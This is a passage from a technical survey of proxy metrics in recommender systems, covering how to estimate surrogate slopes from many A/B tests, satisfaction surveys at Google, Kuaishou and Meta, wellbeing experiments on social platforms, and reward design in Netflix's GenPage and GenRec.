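Companies therefore know much less about changes that start badly. Suppose one in ten of these would eventually turn out well, and a company keeps five of them running each year. The chance that none of the five turns out well is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The company could easily conclude that changes that start badly never recover, even though it regularly abandons some that would have.

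Short tests also miss many light users. Someone with a 1-in-30 chance of opening an app on any given day has only a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test, whereas a daily user is certain to appear. If light users react differently, even a perfect forecast for the people in the test will be wrong for the whole user base.

### Learning a surrogate from many experiments

A company with many completed long tests can use them to learn which early effects predict later ones. Each test supplies one point on a graph, with its effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on the long-term outcome on the other. The slope of the line through these points should show how much the long-term outcome changes with a given gain in the proxy. Workshop participants generally preferred this to fitting an index to logs, because the tests assign treatments at random.

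The obvious method, an ordinary regression, gives the wrong slope. Suppose that raising the proxy by one unit really raises the outcome by 0.2 units. Across experiments, the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 1, so their covariance with the true effects on the outcome is 0.2. Chance differences between the groups add noise with a variance of 3 to the measured proxy effects, and the errors in the two measured effects have a covariance of 1.5. The regression gives

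slope = (0.2 + 1.5) / (1 + 3) = 0.425,

which is more than twice the true value.

The errors are correlated because both effects are measured on the same people. If chance puts more people with free time in the treatment group, both watch time and retention will look higher there. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average, but in any one test they differ slightly, so free time still distorts the slope.

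Placebo tests, where both groups get the same version of the product, show this clearly. The true effect is zero in every test, but the regression gives a slope of 1.5/3 = 0.5. The estimate of 0.425 is a weighted average of the true slope (weight one quarter) and this placebo slope (weight three quarters).

Larger experiments help, but adding more experiments of the same size doesn't, because each has the same kind of error. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the noise terms shrink to 0.3 and 0.15, and the slope falls to 0.35/1.3 ≈ 0.27.

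The regression can even give the wrong sign. Suppose the past tests mostly varied how sensational the headlines were, and each extra unit of clicks lowered the long-term outcome by 0.2. With the same noise, the regression gives (−0.2 + 1.5)/4 ≈ +0.33, so the company concludes that sensational headlines improve the long-term outcome.

Splitting each experiment solves the problem:

1. Divide the users of each experiment at random into halves A and B, and estimate both effects in each half.
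2. Across experiments, calculate the covariance between the proxy effect in A and the outcome effect in B. The errors come from different people and are unrelated, so the result is 0.2 on average.
3. Calculate the covariance between the proxy effect in A and the proxy effect in B. This gives the variance of the true proxy effects, which is 1.
4. Divide: 0.2/1 = 0.2, the true slope.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Halving the number of users doubles the noise variance to 6, so an ordinary regression of B's outcome effects on A's proxy effects would give 0.2/(1 + 6), or about 0.03.

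### Correcting for shared noise

When an experiment shifts the proxy only slightly, noise dominates the result. Economists call this the problem of *weak instruments*, where each experiment is an instrument. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) adapts three methods from economics to product tests.

The *jackknife* leaves out one user at a time and compares that user's data with the effect estimated from everyone else. It works even if the amount of noise varies between experiments, but it has to process every user's data, which is slow on a large platform.

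The *total covariance* method estimates the noise from the whole user base and subtracts it. In the example, this gives (1.7 − 1.5)/(4 − 3) = 0.2. The method needs only summary results from each experiment, but it assumes that users vary to the same degree in all of them.

*Limited information maximum likelihood* (LIML) rescales the graph so that the noise is equally large in every direction, then fits the line closest to the points. In simulations, it was more precise than subtraction when experiments were small, but it became badly biased when treatments also affected the outcome other than through the proxy. The other two methods can tolerate such effects if the InSIDE assumption from the theory section holds.

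The researchers applied the total covariance method to 96 comparisons at Netflix. The uncorrected slope was about 50% larger when they used one million users from each experiment than when they used 15 million, as the theory predicts. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. However, their benchmark was the same correction applied to the full experiments, so the test couldn't reveal an error in the method itself.

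These methods need many long experiments, at least one for each proxy in the index, and most organisations have too few. In a 2026 case study, Day and colleagues at Meta used experiments as instruments to train a model that predicts long-term changes in new experiments. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the model's training penalises large weights, as ridge regression does.

A better estimate of each slope doesn't always lead to a better choice of proxy. Provenzano gives an example with two candidates, A and B, whose true effects have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the effects on the main metric. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so the company observes 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the correct values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. The estimates still vary by chance as much as before, because they come from a limited number of experiments, so the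 company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably as it could without the correction.

Zalando's data appear to be of this kind. Across 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, candidates with more shared noise also tended to follow the main metric, a measure of profit, more closely. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on that metric was real. In simulations based on these data, uncorrected correlations ranked two candidates correctly 82% of the time. Removing all the shared noise reduced this to between 64% and 73%, depending on the method. Correcting only for the noise in the proxy raised it to 85%.

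When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and nearly all the corrections did better. On real held-out experiments, the methods ranked in almost the same order as in the main simulation, although no single difference was statistically significant. A company should therefore check whether shared noise is informative in its own data. It probably won't be if the candidate proxies include clicks and many past tests involved clickbait, because clicks and retention are then correlated across users but not across treatments.

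### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / true variance),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome. The fraction compares the noise in the measured proxy effect with how much the true effect varies between experiments. Noise shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best proxy can change.

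| | r | Noise ÷ true variance in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

*Invented numbers.*

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, although they are less closely related to the outcome than return visits are. In the large test, the team can use return visits instead.

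Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several proxies by treating them like investments in a portfolio. The method favours proxies with high covariance with the outcome and low noise, and avoids giving much weight to two that nearly duplicate each other. They tested it on 307 experiments with a large recommender system, using three proxies that experts considered relevant to long-term user satisfaction.

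The main test scored each proxy on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how often the proxy and the long-term metric were both significant in the same direction, minus how often they were significant in opposite directions. On held-out experiments, the new combination of proxies scored 0.67, and an older method of combining the same proxies scored 0.61. One single proxy also scored 0.61, but it was significant in only 6% of experiments, compared with 18% for the new combination. Shared noise may have raised all these scores, because the proxies and the long-term metric were measured on the same users.

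The estimated quality of the new combination was only 0.30. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy and the true long-term effect then have the same sign in

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 60%

of experiments. That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, although the figure includes many experiments with tiny effects. Decisions based only on significant results would be right more often.

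Sometimes a team can already see the long-term metric but can't measure it precisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average for this situation ("north star" is the industry's term for a company's main metric):

blended effect = a · (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) · (effect on main metric).

The weight a maximises the expected gain in the main metric when the team launches every change with a significantly positive blended effect. It depends on the noise in each metric and on how closely the true effects are related, which the team estimates from past experiments. As tests get larger, a falls towards zero.

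Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. With fewer than about two million users per arm, the best blend of the two metrics used clicks alone. At five million, the typical size, clicks received 52% of the weight, and at 25 million, plays received about 90%. The blend had a higher estimated gain than either metric alone at every size.

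Relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier as tests grow. Some changes attract clicks without affecting plays, and a larger test is more likely to detect a significant effect on clicks. So in Chou's simulations, following the proxy-only rule led to more launches of useless changes in larger tests, unless the proxy was perfect. Chou concludes that companies with good proxies should run many small tests, while those with poor proxies should run fewer, larger ones.

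### Metric gaming

All these methods assume that the next experiment will resemble past ones. Most workshop participants thought a surrogate works only within one class of experiments, so one learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. At least one participant disagreed and thought a broad metric could work across several classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by how they affect users, since a surrogate should still work when a new change acts through the same mechanism as the old ones.

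*Metric gaming* happens when a team raises the surrogate through a different mechanism than in past tests. The weekly notification described in the theory section is an example. Suppose past tests show that each extra percentage point of activity on day 7 is associated with an extra 0.6 points on day 60. The notification, sent every seven days, raises day-7 activity by 5 points, so the predicted day-60 gain is 3 points. But 60 isn't a multiple of seven, so the app sends nothing that day and the real gain may be zero.

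Nobody has to intend this, since picking the changes with the best day-7 results favours any that happen to work mainly on day 7.

Cunningham and colleagues report that some companies set goals for their teams over 6 to 12 months and measure progress against a holdout group that received none of the new features. A team then gets no credit for gains that have vanished by the end of that period. But this comparison measures all the changes together, so it can't show which of them failed. It also can't detect a harmful change that keeps raising the chosen metric.

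Participants also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a number has moved. Knowing the reason makes gaming easier to spot. If a forecast rises only because of activity on day 7, a manager can ask what happened that day, whereas the reason might be hard to find in a model with hundreds of inputs.

### Using satisfaction as the long-term outcome

In nearly all this work, the long-term outcome is activity or revenue, such as plays at Netflix, profit at Zalando or return visits at Bing. The same methods could be used for satisfaction, but the measurements would be much noisier.

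In the video app's survey, 1,000 people in each half of an experiment answer each month, so the measured effect on satisfaction has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the true effects of different changes have a standard deviation of half a point, the share of variation between experiments that is real is

0.5² / (0.5² + 2.05²) ≈ 6%,

which is even lower than at Zalando.

Suppose the team can measure a proxy precisely, and the experiments' true effects on it have a correlation of 0.5 with their true effects on satisfaction. Noise in the survey reduces the observed correlation to about 0.12, so the team needs about 275 experiments to distinguish it from zero. Each experiment would have to run for three months, even if it started badly, so running them one at a time would take decades. But large platforms run many experiments on the same users at once and randomly assign users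 separately for each, so one survey answer can count towards all of them. If 20 experiments finished every month, the team would have enough after about 14 months.

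## Surveys: asking users and predicting the answers

A company can ask people whether they liked a video, but it can't ask very often. Instead, it usually asks about a small sample of views, trains a model on the answers, and uses the model to predict what people would have said about the rest. Statisticians call this *imputation*, which means filling in missing values with estimates. The company can then rank videos by predicted satisfaction, usually in combination with predicted clicks and watch time.

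The users' answers define the target, so this approach, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, needs no theory of how people choose. The results depend on which views the company asks about, who responds, and what the question measures.

### Who gets asked and who answers

A ranking model has to score every candidate video, including ones that a person would swipe away at once. Kuaishou's one-tap question rarely covers those videos. Google's surveys leave a similar gap, since they ask people to rate something from their recent history, according to *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020). *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta triggers its surveys at random across all recommended videos, whether people watched or skipped them.

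Most people ignore survey questions wherever they appear, and those who answer are not typical. In the Google data, people responded to about 2% of surveys, and response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher.

Suppose half of an app's video views come from regular users and half from occasional ones. Regular users are satisfied with 80% of videos and answer 4% of surveys. Occasional users are satisfied with 40% and answer 1%. The true satisfaction rate is 60%, but regular users supply four fifths of the answers, so the survey shows 72%.

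*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that that kind of user responds. An answer from a regular user then counts 25 times and one from an occasional user 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. But the correction works only for differences the company can observe. Suppose occasional users respond to 1.5% of surveys about videos they liked and 0.67% of surveys about the rest. Their overall response rate is still 1%, so their weight stays the same, but 60% of their answers are now positive and the corrected estimate is 70%.

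Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one network to predict both the answer and the probability of getting one, based on the user, the item and the context. They limited the size of the weights, accepting some bias, because a few very large ones would make training unstable. In a live test, ranking with the corrected predictions reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially among users who rarely respond.

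Non-response also matters when a team uses a survey to judge an A/B test. If a new ranking annoys some people so much that they stop answering, average satisfaction among respondents can rise even though nobody is happier. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes a correction for differences in who responds between the test's two groups. The correction again relies on what the company knows about the people who didn't answer.

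### Google: ignoring engagement that doesn't satisfy

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Google recommender that used survey predictions as a reward, which the team first presented at a 2021 workshop. Users rate items from one to five in the survey, and the team counts four or five as satisfied. In more than two million rated interactions, people tended to get further through items they rated highly, but items they got equally far through still received quite different ratings.

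The recommender is a reinforcement learning agent that proposes items for a later ranking stage. A second part of the same neural network predicts the probability p that the user would be satisfied. It uses what the agent has learned about users and items from plentiful behavioural data, but training on the survey answers does not change what the agent has learned. Most respondents gave high ratings, so a model could appear accurate by predicting that everyone is satisfied. The team therefore gave negative answers three to five times as much weight in training and then rescaled the predictions.

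The reward is

engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a user would watch one video for ten minutes, with p = 0.7, and another for five minutes, with p = 0.9. Ranked by engagement alone, the first video leads by 10 to 5. Multiplying by p still leaves it ahead, by 7 to 4.5. With the cut-off, the first video scores zero and the second ranks higher. In live tests, multiplying without a cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

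The main live test ran for over a month against a version that rewarded engagement alone. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures come from another model's predictions of satisfaction, because actual survey answers were too rare. That model had a different design, but it also learned from survey answers, so the two models could share some errors. The actual answers moved in the same direction, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer one- or two-star ratings. Dislikes also fell by 1.11%, although the team had not trained the satisfaction model on them.

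### Kuaishou: keeping rare answers from getting lost

Answers at Kuaishou are so rare that behaviour would swamp them if engineers simply trained one model on both. Li and colleagues therefore give the questionnaire its own part of the network. Training combines three goals:

- The main part learns from behaviour which videos to rank above others.
- The questionnaire part learns to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.
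- When the two parts look at the same pair of rated videos, training pushes the main part to favour the satisfying one more strongly than the questionnaire part does.

The third goal adapts *direct preference optimisation*, a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the main part ranks videos in the app, so without this goal the questionnaire would have much less influence on what people see. Both parts keep learning as new answers arrive.

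In an offline test on questionnaire answers, the method's top-ranked video was a satisfying one 48% of the time in one part of the app and 51% in another, compared with 47% and 48% for the best alternatives. In a seven-day live test on about 5% of traffic, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in the first part and 0.5% in the second, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

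Li and colleagues interpret the results as sustained value for users, but a week is too short to show that. They also argue that the questionnaire is valid because people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying. This gives the questionnaire some support, but its answers are useful only when they disagree with engagement, because otherwise they add nothing to the engagement data.

### Meta: asking whether people will come back

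Meta's *Retentive Relevance* survey question asks people how likely they are "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Other users answered one of two older questions, about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. The team weighted the answers so that respondents resembled non-respondents in age, region, activity and time on the platform.

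The researchers then predicted who would return the next day. Their baseline model already included each user's activity over the past 28 days and on the day of the survey.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

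*Accuracy in predicting next-day return, from Bakhshi and colleagues.*

A single answer about returning improved the predictions considerably, even though it concerned only one video. The other two questions made no significant difference. "Worth your time" is the closest of the three to satisfaction, but a team that chose its survey question by how well it predicts return visits would discard it. Next-day visits may mostly reflect habit, so "worth your time" could still predict who stays for a year. On this evidence, though, asking people whether they will return and asking whether their time was well spent measure different things.

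A person can also expect to return to something they wish they could resist. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every night and regrets it could truthfully answer "very likely".

The team trained a simple model to predict positive survey answers and used its predictions in ranking. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 get a fixed boost to their usual score, and those below 0.38 lose points in proportion to the shortfall. Videos in between keep their score. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of demotions would be. Wrongly demoted videos lose only part of their score.

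In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or one extra session for every 3,300. Complaints changed more, as reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week test establishes any longer-term value to users.

### What the three live tests measured

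| | Google | Kuaishou | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about one item | How satisfying was it? | Are you satisfied with it? | Will you return for more like it? |
| Use of the prediction | Multiplies the engagement reward | Helps train the ranking model | Raises or lowers the ranking score |
| Length of live test | Over a month | 7 days | 14 days |
| Favourable answers | +0.48% | +0.5% to +0.9% | Not reported |
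| Unfavourable answers | −1.89% | −0.7% to −1.1% | Not reported |
| Use of the product | Satisfying engagement +0.23% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6% | Sessions +0.03% |

*Live results from Christakopoulou and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Bakhshi and colleagues.*

New survey answers are the most valuable part of this evidence, because predicted satisfaction, like any proxy, can be too high for the videos that the ranking selects. If that problem had been severe at Google or Kuaishou, new answers would have stayed the same or become worse. Any team can run the same check. If a model predicts 90% satisfaction for the videos it ranks first, but only 82% of 400 viewers say they are satisfied, the model clearly overestimates satisfaction with those videos, since the margin of error is about four points.

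The changes are small, however, and companies are more likely to publish successful tests than failed ones. Each of the three questions also covers only one item. Someone can be satisfied with each of 50 videos and still wish they had stopped after ten. To detect such regret, the companies would have to ask users about the whole evening, or about the app after three months, and none of these papers reports such a measure.

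### When stated preferences and engagement disagree

Ranking by survey answers would change what people see, and some changes might be unwelcome. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect. Participants liked the political tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking less than the chronological ones, and the selected tweets were also angrier. Across all topics, this ranking raised the anger expressed in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations and hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies by 0.24.

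The researchers then simulated a third timeline. For each person, they took the roughly 20 tweets from both timelines and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see more of. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than the engagement-based one.

But almost all of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. A platform that ranked by stated preferences could therefore make people more comfortable without making them any fairer to their opponents. A variation that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

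In the Twitter audit, users' stated preferences favoured their own political group. By contrast, an earlier Facebook study, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Researchers often treat engagement as impulsive and survey answers as reflective. On that view, preferring one's own political side may be a considered choice as well as a reflex.

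The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other side. Reading tweets one by one in a questionnaire also differs from scrolling through a feed, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### Does continued use show that people are better off?

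Companies could measure retention instead of surveying users if people stayed only with products that improved their lives. Researchers have tested whether they do by paying people to leave a platform. Allcott and colleagues (2020) found that people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who kept it. A later study by Allcott and colleagues found a gain of about 0.06 on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety when people deactivated Facebook before the 2020 election. Both figures come from the summary in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026).

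These people had been using Facebook by choice, so on this measure continued use was a poor guide to wellbeing. The effects are small, though. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Taking a break from Facebook may also help more during an election campaign than at other times.

In a deactivation study, one person leaves while almost everyone they know stays. In the TikTok experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average student lost $55 by leaving alone but gained $24 if everyone left, so the others' departure was worth $79 to a student who had already left. A product can therefore have high retention even if it makes its users worse off as a group, because each user would lose by quitting alone.

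The two kinds of evidence conflict on whether someone is worse off after leaving a platform while others stay. The students expected to be worse off, whereas people who left Facebook reported feeling slightly better. This may be because the platforms, years and participants differ. People may also be wrong about how they would feel, in which case the dollar amounts overstate the value of staying. Or a wellbeing questionnaire may miss things that people value, such as keeping up with friends, and so understate that value. A team that calls one of these measures "welfare" is assuming that it is the more accurate one.

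### Experiments that change the feed

Product teams usually have to decide what to show people who stay on a platform. Two recent experiments measured wellbeing after a change to the feed. Both used browser extensions, so the researchers didn't need the platforms' cooperation.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

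Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Wellbeing did not measurably change in either case. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their normal feeds on their phones, which probably diluted every effect. The team also found no effects in the answers to short questions it placed in the feeds, according to its blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

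In the second experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues studied 664 people for six weeks, hiding toxic posts and comments from some of them and measuring anxiety and depression with standard clinical questionnaires. Hiding this content unexpectedly worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25) and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably the type of content removed and not the gaps in the feed.

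The researchers attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, so hiding the posts also hides what those people are talking about. In support of this, the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics.

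This is one fairly small experiment, and its effect is larger than the effects of leaving Facebook, so the result should be replicated before any company changes its moderation policy. Stray and colleagues found no comparable harm when they combined their five rankings, but only one of the five moved toxic posts down and none was designed to hide them all.

People in the treatment group were no more likely than others to report a change in their experience of social media, which is the most worrying detail for satisfaction surveys. A question about each post couldn't have revealed this harm, because users would never have been asked about the missing posts. To detect it, the team would have needed a wellbeing questionnaire and a randomised comparison group.

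### What should the system aim for?

Vendrov and Nixon argue in their 2019 essay that recommender systems should serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They call this the user's *extrapolated volition*. They propose showing people a monthly summary of how they divided their time between, say, politics, sport and education, with a simple way to set the division they would prefer. They also propose letting people tell the recommender about long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing friends more often.

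In the comments below the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questions both the problem and the remedy. He found the evidence that recommender systems cause serious harm weak, and the authors later added a note agreeing that it was "quite weak and speculative". They maintain that ranking by people's considered judgements would probably be good even if current systems do little harm. Shah replies with ways in which it could go wrong:

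- *Too few judgements.* A company collects a few thousand and trains a reward model on them. The model then gives high scores to dangerous posts of a kind that it never saw in training.
- *Unrepresentative judgements.* The people who supply them dislike mindless fun, so the system takes it away from everyone else.
- *Poor judgements.* People reject everything that seems unvirtuous when they stop to think about it. The app becomes dull, and they leave.

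The systems described above partly answer the first two objections. Google analysed millions of ratings, and Meta's model only adjusts a score that also reflects many other signals, which limits the effect of a badly wrong prediction. Weighting makes respondents more representative, but only on the characteristics the company records. Nobody has answered the third objection, because these surveys collect quick reactions to single videos. Surveys still rarely collect the considered judgements that Vendrov and Nixon have in mind, and people's wish to appear virtuous is most likely to distort those judgements.

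In the same discussion, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raises the more basic difficulty that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. If serving stated preferences makes more people unsubscribe, the engineer asks, does that mean they truly prefer not to have Netflix? The engineer adds that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so it already has a reason to provide what people are willing to pay for.

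The subscription argument is partly convincing. Paying every month is a more deliberate act than watching the next episode, and few people keep Netflix only because their friends do. The argument applies less well to free apps, which earn money from attention, and to platforms that people are afraid to leave while others stay.

Cancellations could mean that people had misjudged what they enjoy, or that they had realised they were happier with less television. Retention is the same in both cases, but a team can tell them apart by surveying everyone in the experiment, including those who cancel. Suppose 90% of people keep their subscriptions under the usual ranking and 85% under one based on stated preferences. After three months, the team asks everyone whether they are content with how they spend their evenings. If 60% of the first group and 66% of the second say yes, the extra cancellations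 were probably not a sign of failure. If the figures are 60% and 54%, people's stated preferences served them badly.

Another commenter suggests, as a minimum standard, that a recommender is aligned if its users are better off with it than without it. A company could test this by switching recommendations off for a random group of users. The commenter had tried to switch them off on YouTube because they took up more time than the commenter wanted to spend.

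### Preferences that people set themselves

Users can also tell a system what they want through its settings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) considers such explicit preferences the most robust evidence of what people want in the long run. Where they are missing, it suggests using surveys or the accounts people choose to follow. When direct evidence is unavailable, it considers predictions based on preferences or survey answers a reasonable alternative.

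This order reflects how directly each kind of evidence shows what a person wants, but the most direct evidence covers the fewest people. The institute accepts that only a fraction of users adjust their settings, and the Netflix engineer says that controls often fail because nobody uses them. A setting is therefore most useful for the person who chose it. If someone asks for no gossip after 10 p.m., the app can comply, but the company still has to predict what everyone else wants.

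Over time, the accounts people follow also come to reflect the ranking as well as their own choices. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them.

The institute recommends checking all these methods by asking people outside the platform whether they regret their time on it or feel they have lost control. For the video app, that would mean contacting a random sample of everyone who had an account three months ago, including people who have since deleted it.

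## Deployed recommender systems that are rewarded with a proxy

Google, Kuaishou and Meta train parts of their ranking systems on users' survey answers. Other systems compute their reward entirely from user behaviour. A proxy used as the reward affects every recommendation, whereas one used only to judge A/B tests affects a limited number of launch decisions. Training also pushes the system towards whatever raises the proxy, including recommendations that the proxy scores too highly.

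### Why retention makes a poor reward

Retention is difficult to use directly as a reward, even when a company's goal is to keep its users. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using logs from a Google platform with billions of users. Of two million people who visited only occasionally, 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. In a longer analysis, the change took a median of 14 weeks. A system that waited for this reward would learn nothing for months, and most users would never produce any.

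It is also hard to tell how much one recommendation affects what someone does over the following months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare this to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They had two ways of choosing a podcast to recommend on Spotify, and knew from several A/B tests that one led to much more listening. But when they measured each user's total podcast listening over the next 60 days, even 2.56 million recommendations were too few to tell the two apart. The standard error was over 350 times larger than with their own method. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching that method's precision would take about 350², or 120,000, times as much data.

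Their method is more precise partly because it counts only listening to the recommended podcast. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose how long a period a reward should cover, as a speaker pointed out in 2024 at QCon SF, a software conference. A reward that covers a longer period correlates more closely with the long-term metric, but a single recommendation has less influence on that reward.

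### Scoring each reaction at Netflix

Netflix rewards its recommender for reactions that it can observe soon after a recommendation. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that builds the whole Netflix homepage, choosing the rows and the titles in them. Every title on the page gets a score based on what the member did with it. A series that a member binge-watches in one night scores higher than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they abandon gets a negative score. The reward for the page is the sum of these scores.

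The sign of each score determines whether the network treats a title as a good or bad choice, and the size determines how much the example counts. If three titles score +3, +0.5 and −1, the first two are positive examples with weights of 3 and 0.5, and the third is a negative example with a weight of 1. The network learns to estimate the value of each possible next title, then fills the page by repeatedly adding the one with the highest estimated value.

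Netflix has several ways to decide which behaviour deserves a high score. In *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction*, Joshi, Kohli and colleagues (2024) list correlations, causal estimates from logs and combined results from past A/B tests. They warn that biased evidence can mislead. For instance, members watch prominently displayed titles more often, so a team could mistake the effect of position for a sign of satisfaction.

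The company then tunes the reward through further A/B tests. If a new model earns far more reward on old data but doesn't improve the long-term metric in a live test, the reward may be at fault, and the team can adjust the scores and try again. But these adjustments bring the reward closer to whatever the live test measures. If that is engagement, they can't correct a reward that counts compulsive viewing as satisfaction. A binge could reflect either, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model both valuable and moreish content lengthen sessions.

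In a live test, the new homepage raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24%, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. The test compared the new network with a mature system made up of several models. It shows that a network can learn from this reward well enough to replace that system, but not how much of the gain came from the reward.

Wang, Pan and colleagues also guard against errors in the estimated values by adding random titles as negative examples during training. This lowers the estimates for titles that members rarely see. Otherwise, a niche title could reach the top of the page because of a few lucky results. But the lower estimates also make it harder for niche titles to reach the few people who would love them, the group that loses most in Besbes and colleagues' model.

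A second version uses reinforcement learning to optimise the page as a whole. It needs a reward model to predict the scores of pages that no member has seen, and the system could learn to produce pages that this model overrates. To limit this, training includes a penalty for moving too far from the pages Netflix already produces. In offline tests this version chose more varied titles, although it was not rewarded for variety. Netflix had not yet launched it when the paper appeared in June 2026.

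Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, apply a similar reward to a language model that reads a member's viewing history as text and ranks the catalogue. They describe the true long-term metrics as noisy and delayed, so they use proxies learned from past data to weight each training example. The model improved on Netflix's existing ranker in a large A/B test.

### Rewarding what precedes frequent visits

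Wang, Sharma and colleagues looked for their proxies systematically. They began with behaviour that a recommender can influence within weeks:

- how varied the topics are that a person views
- how often the person returns to the same item
- how much of each item they finish
- how many topics they return to repeatedly
- how soon they come back to the homepage, the search page or the page that plays an item.

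They then compared occasional visitors who became frequent ones with those who didn't. Those who became frequent visitors came to view more topics, but their interests also became more concentrated on a few favourites. The share of their topics that they returned to repeatedly rose from 15% to 47%. As people visited more often, variety fell when measured by the number of topics per item viewed, but rose when measured by *entropy*, which is higher when viewing is spread over more topics and more evenly among them.

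Next, the researchers trained a model to predict from four weeks of behaviour who would be a frequent visitor after five months. It ranked a future frequent visitor above another user 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had viewed similar numbers of items, this fell to between 57% and 63%, so part of the original accuracy probably came from how active people already were. Entropy and the time between homepage visits were consistently among the best predictors. The researchers argue that a pattern is more likely to be a cause if it predicts well in many groups, but free time could produce the same pattern in every group.

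They tested each proxy by adding it to the reward of a live reinforcement-learning recommender. For variety, the formula was

new reward = old reward × exp(5 × change in entropy).

Suppose someone has recently watched eight gossip videos and two repair tutorials, each with a single topic. Another gossip video lowers the entropy, so its reward is multiplied by 0.88. The multiplier is 1.5 for a third tutorial and 3.7 for a first cookery video. An item that the user ignores earns nothing, so the system can't gain by showing a variety of things that nobody watches.

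The second proxy multiplied the reward by 11 if the user watched the item and soon returned to the homepage for another substantial viewing. Both rewards led to more frequent visits, and the effect of the variety reward grew during the experiment. The variety reward also raised "overall enjoyment", a measure the researchers don't define. They show the gains only in graphs and withhold several thresholds for business reasons.

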